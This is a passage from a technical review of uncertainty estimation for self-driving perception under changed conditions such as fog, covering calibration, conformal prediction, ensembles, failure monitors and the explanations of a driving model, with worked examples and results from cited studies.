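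Here the assumption of independence makes the car too cautious. When fog causes two detectors to miss the same pedestrian, the same assumption makes the system look safer than it is. Engineers therefore can't assume independence and expect to err on the safe side. The same issue applies to KLDrive, which builds its description of the scene from several detectors.

Existing systems only partly model dependence. Ali and colleagues estimate the sensor's movement and the objects' positions together, because an error in the sensor's position shifts every object it observes. But the finished map stores a separate mean, spread and count for each object, without the correlation needed for the "behind" calculation. PUF treats the detections in a frame as independent to save time. Networks that use information from neighbours, like the one by Heinert and colleagues, can improve the estimate for each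 part, but separate estimates still don't specify how likely the estimates are to be wrong together.

Small errors in individual probabilities also compound when conditions change. Suppose that in dense fog the map still gives each cell a 0.99 probability of being free, but only 95% of those cells are free. If the cells are independent, a 20-cell path is clear with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, but the planner still uses 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

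Engineers can avoid some of these problems by testing the combined probability directly. They can collect the stretches of road that the graph rated 95% likely to be clear and count how many were. Kängsepp and Kull took this approach with their probability of an undetected pedestrian in a region, which needed its own correction. This takes more data, because 20 cells now provide one test case instead of 20. A test of clear paths also doesn't validate other combinations, such as the probability that the pedestrian is both behind the van and about to move.

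### What an engineer can read from the graph

A scene graph can be useful even if its numbers are not calibrated, because it separates kinds of doubt that a single score combines. In the van scene, the graph would show that it is fairly uncertain whether anyone is there, that "pedestrian" is the most likely class, and that the person's estimated position is just outside the lane. An engineer reviewing a sudden stop could find out which of these entries the planner used.

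The relations help engineers find similar cases. After one bad detection behind a van, an engineer could search a year of recordings for every person "behind" a parked vehicle and compare the entries with the labels. Ali and colleagues tested simple searches of this kind on indoor scenes, with about 15 requests per scene, such as finding the chair next to the computer. In the apartment scene, the first answer was right for 65% of requests when the graph compared the objects' full extents, and for 47% when it only measured the distance between their centres. In the office scene, the two versions did equally well. The graph is therefore a practical index of scenes, although a search will not return objects that perception missed.

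The cause of an error is harder to read from the graph. A wide spread on the pedestrian's position would look the same whether it came from fog, the van or a dirty sensor. An uncertain "behind" edge could reflect doubt about either object. In PUF, the final value of an edge adds evidence from images to a prior from training data, so an engineer can tell the two apart only if the software also stores them separately.

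A narrow spread can be misleading too. In the simulated subway station, the average position error in the map by Ali and colleagues fell from 0.55 to 0.10 metres when they replaced the estimated sensor movements with the true ones, so errors in the estimated movements had caused most of the position error. But the stated spread of each position depends on the object's extent and the number of points recorded on it. Movement errors may make the object look somewhat larger, but they don't reduce the number of points. An engineer who saw a narrow spread would learn that the sensor had recorded many points on the object, but could easily overlook the movement errors.

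PRIMEDrive-CoT's written explanations need similarly careful interpretation. "Nearby pedestrian" may be a good explanation for braking, but it doesn't explain why the pedestrian detection was uncertain. The system also produces heat maps of the image regions that most influenced its network. Mandalika and colleagues show examples in which these regions contain relevant vehicles and pedestrians. The heat maps make the decisions easier to check by eye, but a detector can respond to the right region and still get the class or distance wrong.

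To test whether people can correctly identify an error's cause from the graph, engineers would have to create errors with known causes. They could replay the same street with added fog, with a virtual van in front of the pedestrian, with the camera tilted by one degree or with part of the lidar data removed. For each version, they would record which entries in the graph became more uncertain and ask someone who doesn't know what changed to name the cause. With four equally common causes, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so answers based on the graph would have to be right clearly more often than that.

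The experiments described above instead measure the accuracy of maps, the number of relations found, class predictions, collision warnings and driving decisions. Liang and colleagues came fairly close to testing the uncertainty estimates when they added noise of known strength to CURVE's input features. They reported that its performance fell more slowly than that of other systems. This result concerns robustness and doesn't show whether the uncertainty rose on the relations that the noise had damaged. They also state that CURVE does not aim to identify true causal graphs, so an engineer shouldn't read the edges that remain after its deletions as the causes of a collision or a perception error.

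## Why an estimate can fail when conditions change

Fog makes perception less accurate, but the uncertainty estimates don't necessarily rise with the errors. Engineers fit networks, recalibration functions and conformal intervals to data from particular conditions, and each can mislead a planner when conditions change.

### Error tracking

An uncertainty signal tracks errors within a condition, such as fog, if wrong boxes have higher uncertainty than right ones. A planner needs this to choose which box to check against the radar. The signal tracks errors across conditions if average uncertainty is higher in the conditions where perception makes more errors, which the planner needs in order to slow the car when it enters fog.

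A signal can have either property without the other. Suppose 10% of boxes are wrong in clear weather and 40% in fog, and a test set has equally many boxes from each:

| Uncertainty | Clear, right | Clear, wrong | Fog, right | Fog, wrong | Average, clear | Average, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail signal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Weather signal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

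Within each kind of weather, the detail signal perfectly separates right boxes from wrong ones, but it falls in fog even though the error rate quadruples. A cut-off at 0.3 would therefore catch every error in clear weather and none in fog. The weather signal rises with the error rate but can't distinguish between boxes in fog. The two signals have similar AUROCs on the pooled test set, 0.76 and 0.70, which don't show either weakness.

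The weather signal has a counterpart outside driving. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses ViLU, a small network that learns from labelled examples to predict when a general image classifier will be wrong. It works on photographs of a lynx, but on cartoons of a lynx it tends to give high uncertainty whether the classifier is right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues instead model where each class lies in the classifier's feature space and update that model on unlabelled images as they arrive. The update relies on the classifier's own predictions, so if a classifier kept mistaking cyclists in fog for pedestrians, the pedestrian region could drift towards those cyclists until they looked like typical pedestrians.

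### The hopeful argument

Much of the hope for uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar conditions rests on the argument that unfamiliar input both raises epistemic uncertainty and causes errors, so raised uncertainty indicates errors.

Even if both premises hold, a perfect novelty detector can miss most errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 boxes show something unfamiliar, and 30% of these are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The detector flags all 500 and catches 150 errors, or 24% of the total. It misses the 475 errors on familiar input, which have other causes, such as occlusion. Although 70% of the flagged boxes are correct, the flags are still useful because a flagged box is six times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

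The premises themselves are also doubtful.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

The delivery robot whose features lie among those of pedestrians is a case of feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to the same features. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a classifier may do better on its training data by relying on accidental patterns and discarding much of its input, including whatever later changes on the road. Some training objectives also encourage collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows this for one method that was meant to give high uncertainty far from the training data.

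Test accuracy does not show whether a network's uncertainty estimate will fail when conditions change. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks on a two-class toy dataset. Both are about 99% accurate, but one has strongly correlated features for the two classes, which can make its uncertainty estimate unreliable.

One remedy is to make the network preserve distances. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′ with features *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x*′), training or design enforces

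*a*‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *b*‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The left-hand inequality rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that such constraints do reduce collapse, mostly thanks to residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a method that needs no retraining.

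Engineers can test for collapse by comparing how densely the training features surround familiar and unfamiliar inputs. According to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), no collapse has occurred if the two ranges of density don't overlap. But this result applies only to the unfamiliar inputs the engineers tested.

Preserving more information can also reduce performance. In the 2023 experiments, a network forced to encode colour performed worse on coloured digits after training on ordinary ones. A detector that ignores brightness may recognise pedestrians better at dusk, but its features then can't be used to detect that dusk differs from the training conditions.

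### Agreement on a wrong answer

Ensembles measure unfamiliarity by disagreement, and members with the same training data can share a mistake. For *M* members that estimate a distance *y* as *y*ₘ, with average *ȳ*,

(1/*M*) Σ (*y*ₘ − *y*)² = (*ȳ* − *y*)² + (1/*M*) Σ (*y*ₘ − *ȳ*)².

The left side is the average squared error, and the last term is the disagreement. The remaining term is the error the members share, which does not affect the disagreement. If four members place a pedestrian at 23.9, 24.0, 24.0 and 24.1 metres and the true distance is 20 metres, their average is off by 4 metres, but their standard deviation is only 7 centimetres.

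### Unfamiliar but handled correctly

Unfamiliar input does not always cause errors. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) points out that a new combination of familiar features is, strictly, outside the training distribution, although a good model may well handle it. A pedestrian with a yellow umbrella beside a red van may be a new combination but still be easy to detect.

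The best recent evidence comes from outside driving. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction in everyday language into robot-arm movements. They ran 6,000 simulated attempts, 500 under each of 12 kinds of shift, and used AUROC to measure how well various signals separated failed attempts from successful ones. Because every attempt in a group underwent the same kind of shift, the AUROCs measure how well a signal tracks errors within a condition.

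| Signal | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.362 | 0.948 | 0.625 |
| Error of a network trained to recognise familiar features | 0.542 | 0.968 | 0.736 |
| Disagreement among slightly altered copies of the model | 0.640 | 0.961 | 0.866 |

The score of 0.362 means that failed attempts looked more familiar than successful ones. Lee and Har conclude that the variation in scores is consistent with the idea that novelty in a model's representations doesn't necessarily mean failure, since successful attempts can also look unfamiliar. The score of 0.968 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the robot failed in only about 11 of those 500 attempts. Disagreement was the better signal on average, but it was also weak for one shift in object positions.

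Novelty did best in Lee and Har's test on a real robot, which had trained with a green cup and had to pick up a black one. Over 50 attempts, the trained novelty network had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for disagreement. The researchers suggest that novelty and failure may be more closely linked when the robot has a single, constrained task. A car on public roads meets a much greater variety of scenes, so the simulated results seem more relevant, though neither test involved driving.

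### One score in two kinds of weather

Recalibration doesn't depend on detecting novelty, but it fails when the same score corresponds to different accuracies in different conditions. Suppose boxes with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. A recalibration function *g* that takes only the score would need *g*(0.9) to be 0.9 for clear frames and 0.6 for foggy ones. No function can return both values, so neither more data nor a more flexible method than temperature scaling would help.

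If 10% of the boxes with this score come from fog, the pooled frequency is

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87.

An engineer who checks the pooled data sees a gap of three percentage points and may consider the detector well calibrated. Changing the output to 0.87 removes even that gap. This output implies 13 false alarms per 100 boxes, but in fog there would be 40. The pooled fraction of correct boxes also depends on how many boxes come from fog. If half did, it would be 0.75 with the same detector.

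The function could take the weather as a second input, so that *g*(0.9, fog) = 0.6. This needs labelled boxes from fog and a car that can recognise fog, as does separate conformal calibration for each group.

### Exchangeability and the price of losing it

Conformal intervals have a guarantee that recalibrated scores lack, but it assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. A new box's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the held-out errors. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. A sequence of 999 clear-weather boxes followed by a foggy one is not, because the foggy box has a fixed place in the order, and its error is more likely to have a high rank.

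Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the coverage that this can cost. They give each held-out example a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and use a weighted list of errors to set the interval. Ordinary split conformal prediction is the case in which every weight is 1. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − *α* − (Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ).

Here *d*ᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole list of errors changes when example *i* and the new one swap places. For independent examples,

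*d*ᵢ ≤ 2*δ*ᵢ − *δ*ᵢ²,

where *δ*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the two examples' error distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap. If errors above 0.8 metres occur 10% of the time in clear weather and 40% in fog, the distance is at least 0.3.

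Suppose it is exactly 0.3, so *d*ᵢ is at most 0.51 for a clear box, and the held-out set has 900 clear boxes and 99 foggy ones. For a new box in fog and a target of 90%, the choice of weight for the clear boxes gives:

| Weight of a clear box | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 44% |
| 0.05 | 16 points | 74% |
| 0 | 0 points | 90% |

The last row uses only the 99 foggy boxes, so its interval is less stable. With all weights at 1, actual coverage would be about 60% or slightly more, so the bound is conservative here. Distances between errors also give a much better bound than distances between images. Foggy and clear images can nearly always be told apart, so the distance between them is close to 1 even if the errors barely differ.

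The bound holds for any kind of shift, but an engineer can't calculate it without knowing the errors in fog. It also doesn't show whether coverage will rise or fall. Barber and colleagues note that coverage falls if the true values become more scattered and rises if they become less so, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen without further assumptions.

### Weights from the new conditions

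If engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can recover the full guarantee for covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each held-out example by the likelihood ratio

*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*).

If 5% of held-out boxes are foggy and 50% of new boxes will be foggy, each foggy held-out box gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each clear one gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. The weighted errors then resemble errors from the new conditions.

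They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise with five input variables. For a target of 90%, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. The true weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and weights that a classifier estimated gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial, because a few examples dominated. The effective number of examples is roughly

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²,

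which for 950 clear and 50 foggy boxes with the weights above is about 190 instead of 1,000.

The method requires *p*(*y* | *x*) to stay the same. It also needs the likelihood ratio, which engineers can estimate from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. This becomes difficult if the two sets barely overlap. Even with five variables, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an example was new, which made the example's weight infinite. The researchers therefore capped the classifier's probabilities. Camera images have millions of values, and dense fog that never appears in the held-out data has no finite weight.

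Sometimes a simpler variable, such as fog level, accounts for the whole shift. If images at each fog level look as they did before and only the frequency of each level has changed, the weights depend only on the old and new frequencies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains a similar correction for label shift, with weights based on how common each label has become.

### Feedback that arrives too late

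Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require any knowledge of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted error rate after every prediction:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. A smaller *α*ₜ makes the next interval wider. With a target *α* of 0.1 and their step size *γ* of 0.005, a miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so the changes balance when one interval in ten misses. Starting from *α*₁ = 0.1, the average miss rate over *T* predictions differs from 10% by at most

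(0.9 + 0.005) / (0.005*T*) = 181/*T*,

whatever happens to the data.

The 181/*T* guarantee tightens slowly for a car. With one prediction per frame and ten frames per second, getting within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 frames, or half an hour. If the car enters fog and 40% of its intervals start to miss, each frame lowers *α*ₜ by 0.0015 on average, so a drop from 0.10 to 0.02 takes at least 53 frames. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 53 metres in that time, and the pedestrian by the van is 20 metres away. A larger step speeds up the adjustment but makes the intervals fluctuate. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also describes most existing methods as slow to adapt.

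The calculation also assumes that the car learns the true value immediately, but the car can check a forecast of a pedestrian's position one second ahead only after that second has passed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of *τ* steps splits the updates into *τ* interleaved sequences, each updated using only its own past results. With the same settings, the bound becomes 181*τ*/*T*. At ten frames per second, a one-second delay makes *τ* = 10, so the half hour becomes five hours.

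The harm from delayed feedback depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay *τ* with a memory length *L*, the time over which past errors remain informative. In one of their simulations, the correlation between errors *τ* steps apart is e^(−*τ*/*L*). With *L* = 19.5 steps, it is 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 40, when the feedback comes from conditions that have largely passed. The ratio *τ*/*L* explained performance well in that simulation but less well in others. They also warn that good average coverage can hide severe undercoverage just after a shift.

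Some feedback never arrives, and on the road it may be missing precisely when perception fails, because a lost track leaves nothing to compare. If half of the misses go undetected, the update settles at an observed miss rate of 10%, while the actual rate is 18%. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats lost feedback as a special case of delay, and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) has the system request the true values it needs. Human labels would correct the error, but they would arrive far too late to help the car respond to the pedestrian by the van.

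### What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

Whether a remedy exists in principle depends on which part of the distribution has changed:

| Change | Example | What a remedy needs | Are unlabelled data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, within the range of the held-out data | Fog becomes more frequent | The ratio of new to old inputs | Yes, if the ratio can be estimated |
| Frequency of labels | More children among the pedestrians | The ratio of new to old label frequencies | Often, if each class looks as before |
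| Inputs outside that range | Fog thicker than any in the held-out data | Labelled examples of the new fog | They may reveal the change, but not the error rate |
| Relation between image and label | The same posture at the kerb now more often precedes a step into the road | True outcomes or an independent measurement | No |

Unlabelled images contain information about *p*(*x*) only. Suppose 10% of people who stand at the kerb in a certain posture step out within two seconds in one city, and 30% do in another, while the images from both cities have the same distribution. Any method that uses only images then produces the same forecasts and uncertainties in both. Novelty detectors flag nothing unusual, and weighted conformal prediction gives every example a weight of 1. Adaptive conformal inference uses what the pedestrians did, so it can adjust, but only after enough of them have stepped out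 unexpectedly.

A tilted camera is easier to detect. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and tilts by one degree, a network that infers distance from the point where an object meets the road may place an object 20 metres away at 26 metres. The tilt also shifts the horizon in every image, which could look unusual, but a sloping road can have the same effect in a single frame. A lidar measurement of the object would reveal the error because it provides the distance, which the images alone don't determine.

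## What experiments under shifted conditions have found

Few experiments under shifted conditions measure both calibration and ranking, and several of the best-known ones use image classifiers or simulators. Most of them alter clear-weather recordings instead of collecting data in bad weather.

### Early results

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found that the calibration of ordinary image classifiers got worse as they corrupted the test images more severely. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worked well on clean images, but ensembles were better calibrated under heavy corruption.

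Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained driving networks in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, none of which the training included. Each network in their ensemble estimates how likely an expert driver would be to take a given path, and the variance of the log-likelihoods across networks is the uncertainty. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the signal four seconds before it. The ensemble's variance gave a useful warning, while the likelihood from a single network did not. They plot this result without an AUROC, so it is hard to compare with later work.

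For semantic segmentation, the main shared test is the BRAVO challenge, which Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) describe in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. Its street images include real fog, night, rain and snow as well as artificial raindrops and lens flare. The organisers credit large-scale pre-training and simple network designs for the best results. The challenge combines several measures of reliability in one index, so a high placing doesn't show whether calibration or ranking remained good.

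### Synthetic and natural shift

Experiments with synthetic shifts and those with natural shifts provide evidence with nearly opposite strengths. Researchers create synthetic shifts by altering existing recordings, for instance by adding fog to clear images. Natural shifts occur when the car records real fog or drives in another city.

Synthetic fog lets researchers compare images of the same street with and without fog. The original labels still apply, so the fog must have caused any change in the calibration error. Researchers can also increase the fog's density step by step. But they add only the effects they know how to simulate. Pedestrians stay where they were on the clear day, the road stays dry, and no drops collect on the lens. Many programs also alter each frame separately, whereas real fog persists from one frame to the next.

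Artificial-looking corruption may also be easier to recognise than real weather. A novelty detector could then give high uncertainty because of the artificial texture, and its test results would overstate how well it works in real fog.

Natural shifts change many things at once, which makes their results more relevant but harder to explain. When Schröder and colleagues moved from nuScenes to their own road data, the detector's longer range explained only about half of the rise in calibration error. In a test in another city, a rise in error could likewise come from the buildings, the mix of vehicles or the people who drew the bounding boxes.

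Simulators such as CARLA give researchers complete control over a scene, but they introduce a further shift, because a detector trained on photographs is tested on rendered images even when the simulated weather is clear. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, which relies mainly on CARLA, notes that the simulator simplifies weather effects and leaves out motion blur.

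### Adjusting scores for unfamiliar objects

Beemelmanns and colleagues report the most detailed calibration results on shifted driving data. Detections with a confidence score of 0.9 can be correct at different rates in clear air and in fog. Their method, Query2Uncertainty, addresses this by giving the recalibration function a second input, which measures how similar each detected object is to the network's training data.

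The method works on 3D detectors of the DETR family. By the last layer, each query that has found an object is a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers collect the vectors that matched real objects in the training data and fit a normalizing flow, a network that models a probability density, to each class. On the road, the software uses the flows to compute a density for every new query, then calculates *z*, the number of standard deviations the query's rescaled log density is above or below the average in the clear calibration data. A strongly negative *z* means the query is unfamiliar.

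The simplest version adjusts the temperature for each box:

*T*(*z*) = *T* × (1 + *γ* tanh(*sz*)).

*T* and *s* are fitted on clear held-out data. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so *γ* limits the adjustment. The researchers set *γ* to 0.2 for class scores, which keeps the temperature within 20% of its usual value. A box that would normally score 0.90 can therefore drop only to 0.86, however unfamiliar it looks. If such boxes are right 60% of the time in fog, this correction is far too small. A higher temperature also moves every score towards 0.5, so a faint box at 0.20 could rise to 0.24.

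The version based on isotonic regression is less restricted. It first combines the score *p* with the density,

*u* = *w*₁*p* + *w*₂*z* + *b*,

and then fits a non-decreasing function to *u*. With *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0.05 and *b* = 0, a box that scores 0.7 and lies two standard deviations below the average density gets the same *u* as a typical box that scores 0.6. Both then receive the same probability.

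The researchers tested a camera detector, PETR, and a lidar detector built on the SECOND encoder. They calibrated on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested on the rest. For synthetic shifts, they used the MultiCorrupt benchmark, which corrupts nuScenes data at three levels of severity. For a natural shift, they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

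The next table gives the D-ECE for isotonic regression with and without the density. In both cases the researchers fitted a separate function for each class and averaged the error over score cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60. Results under corruption are also averaged over the three severity levels.

| Condition | Camera, scores only | Camera, with density | Lidar, scores only | Lidar, with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
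| Original data | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 7.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| Fog | 5.9% | 6.9% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Motion blur | 6.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Excess brightness | 9.1% | 8.7% | – | – |
| Darkness | 8.4% | 6.5% | – | – |
| Fewer laser beams | – | – | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Fewer lidar points | – | – | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Spatial misalignment | – | – | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Average over corruptions | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
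| Boston to Singapore | 5.1% | 3.6% | – | – |

On average, the density reduced the error under corruption only slightly, and in fog it made calibration worse for both detectors. The camera's average improvement comes entirely from darkness. Over the other four corruptions, its average error was 7.2% with isotonic regression alone and 7.4% with the density added. D-ECE doesn't measure the direction of an error, so these figures don't show whether the density lowered the scores in fog too much or too little. The tables also give no confidence intervals, so differences this small could be due to chance.

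The better evidence for the method comes from the change of city, where the density cut the error by 29% compared with a strong baseline. It would be useful to know whether this also holds for other pairs of cities and for lidar.

Fitting a separate recalibration function for each class reduced calibration error more than using the density did. Under corruption, the camera's D-ECE was 13.0% without recalibration and 12.0% with a single isotonic function for all classes. Separate functions reduced it to 7.4%, more than 40% below the uncalibrated level, and the density removed only another 0.2 percentage points. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that standard recalibration falls back almost to the uncalibrated level under corruption, which is true of the single function but not of the separate ones.

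The comparison with other recalibration methods is therefore demanding, but the comparison with ensembles and dropout is much less so because the software grouped their boxes poorly in crowded scenes. The ensemble had a D-ECE of 9.1% on the original camera data, no better than the single detector's 8.6%, and its mAP was five points lower. The results under corruption do not include ensembles, so Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles hold up better than temperature scaling remains untested on these detectors.

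The researchers also adjusted the predicted variances of each box and measured the error as the area between stated and actual coverage. For lidar positions, this error was 1.5% on the original data with or without the density. Under corruption, it rose to 5.3% without the density and 4.0% with it. The density helped most in snow, where it cut the error from 4.5% to 2.2%. Under spatial misalignment, the density raised the error from 7.6% to 8.9%, above the 8.2% of the raw variances. This is probably because a misaligned point cloud still contains ordinary-looking cars, only in the wrong places, so their queries remain familiar.

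In Singapore, the density hardly improved the camera's position uncertainty estimates beyond what temperature scaling achieved. The coverage error was 10.1% for the raw variances, 8.6% after temperature scaling and 8.4% with the density. The camera's average under synthetic corruption was 3.5%. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest that geometric features change relatively little between cities, but the higher error in Singapore is evidence against this. Part of the gap may come from training on Boston alone, which leaves the detector with less data.

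The study reports no AUROC for errors, so these results don't show whether the density helps to rank correct boxes above wrong ones. It could improve the ranking, because the flows learn from queries that found real objects, and a false alarm may therefore have a low density even in clear weather. The flows take about 9 milliseconds per batch of 300 queries on a data-centre processor. A simpler density model, a mixture of normal distributions, takes 0.6 milliseconds and was almost as well calibrated under corruption, with a camera D-ECE of 7.4% compared with 7.2% for the flows.

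### Internal features against simpler signals

Query2Uncertainty assumes that a network's internal features hold information about reliability that its outputs lack. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested a version of this assumption by training small networks to predict failures from internal features, from information available outside the driving network, or from both.

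The first driving network they monitored was LaneSegNet, which draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images. A frame counts as a failure if the predicted lanes are on average more than half a metre from the real ones they match. The second was VAD, which plans a path from camera images. For VAD, the outside information consists of the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The table gives the AUROC for several kinds of failure:

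| Failure | Internal features | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Path more than 2 m from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
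| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

Internal features alone predicted most failures well, but adding them to the outside information never produced a statistically clear improvement. For lanes, the AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Combining the two monitors' final scores raised the AUROC by 0.007, with an interval that also included zero.

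Internal features showed no clear advantage over the outside monitor, even on the last two failures, which depend on road boundaries and other road users that the monitor has no data about. Advani and colleagues included these two because they define some of the other failures by how far the planned path is from the human driver's, which could give an unfair advantage to a monitor that receives the planned path.

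Whether internal features outperformed outside information depended on which outside information was used as the baseline. For a combined failure measure (a path far from the human driver's or a collision), internal features had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the planned path and the command together and 0.753 for the car's motion and the command. A study with either baseline could have concluded that a monitor needs access to the network. But all the outside information together reached 0.900. By this standard, TRIM's comparison used a weak baseline, CenterPoint's highest score, which internal features beat easily.

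Feature novelty predicted failures much less well than trained monitors did. For VAD, novelty in the image features predicted the combined failure measure with an AUROC of 0.500, and novelty in the bird's-eye-view features with 0.526, both close to chance. For LaneSegNet, novelty in the bird's-eye-view features reached 0.729. A plausible reason is that unusual scenery can directly degrade a lane map, while planning errors also occur in familiar scenes.

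A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising a type of situation. The driving command alone had an AUROC of 0.795 for errors in the final direction, because such errors are more common in turns. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors were close to chance. Mixing clear and foggy frames in one test could produce misleadingly high AUROCs in the same way.

All of these results come from the standard validation data without an added shift, and Advani and colleagues leave shifts to later work. Internal features could become more valuable in fog if the outputs stop reflecting the problem, but shifts in those features could equally make a trained monitor unreliable. The lane test also leaves out missed lanes, because it measures only predicted lanes that match a real one. The study therefore doesn't refute Query2Uncertainty, but it suggests a stronger test, which would compare the density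 with a recalibration function that also takes into account each box's distance and size, the number of lidar points on it and a simple measure of fog.

### Explanations that sound equally certain

Some recent driving models explain their plans in words. If a model's explanations became more hesitant in fog, the rest of the system could use that as a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examined the explanations of Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter model that produces a planned path and a short reason for it. Both work at NVIDIA, which developed the model.

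One experiment ran the model on 1,996 driving clips, first with the original images and then with eight synthetic perturbations. These were four levels of random noise, two changes in brightness, and light and heavy fog, with visibility of roughly 500 and 100 metres. Each pair of runs used the same random seed, so any change in the output came from the images.

The explanations did not become more cautious when the images were corrupted. In one example, the original explanation is that the car should keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead. With heavy noise, the explanation is that the car can stay in its lane because nothing important needs attention. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the model's confidence as essentially identical in clear and corrupted images. They support this with examples of wording but report no measurement, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its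 words. The claim seems plausible, but it is unknown how often the explanations hedge in either condition.

They then tested whether a change in the explanation could serve as a warning. Their monitor raises an alarm if even one word differs from the explanation for the original images. It should detect cases in which the planned path deviates from the original plan by more than a set amount:

| Perturbation | Explanation changed | Path deviated | AUROC | Average distance from the human driver's path |
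|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.00 m |
| Mild noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.873 | 2.01 m |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.864 | 2.06 m |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.749 | 2.09 m |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.754 | 2.06 m |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.681 | 2.30 m |

Across the eight perturbations, those that changed more explanations also changed the paths more, with a correlation of 0.99. Within a condition, a changed explanation became a less reliable sign of a deviating path as the images got worse. The explanation stayed the same for 23% of the deviating paths in light fog and 40% in heavy fog. The researchers suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation defaults to likely phrases when the images contain little information.

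Paths with a changed explanation deviated by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres for the rest. These deviations are smaller than they sound, because the measure is the square root of the summed squared distances over all 64 points of a path. A deviation of 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical distance of 21.8/√64, or about 2.7 metres, per point, and the alarm threshold of 5 metres corresponds to about 0.6 metres. The mean deviation over all runs, about 10 metres, can't be an average distance per point either, because the two paths were each about 2 metres from the human driver's on average and so at most about 4 metres apart.

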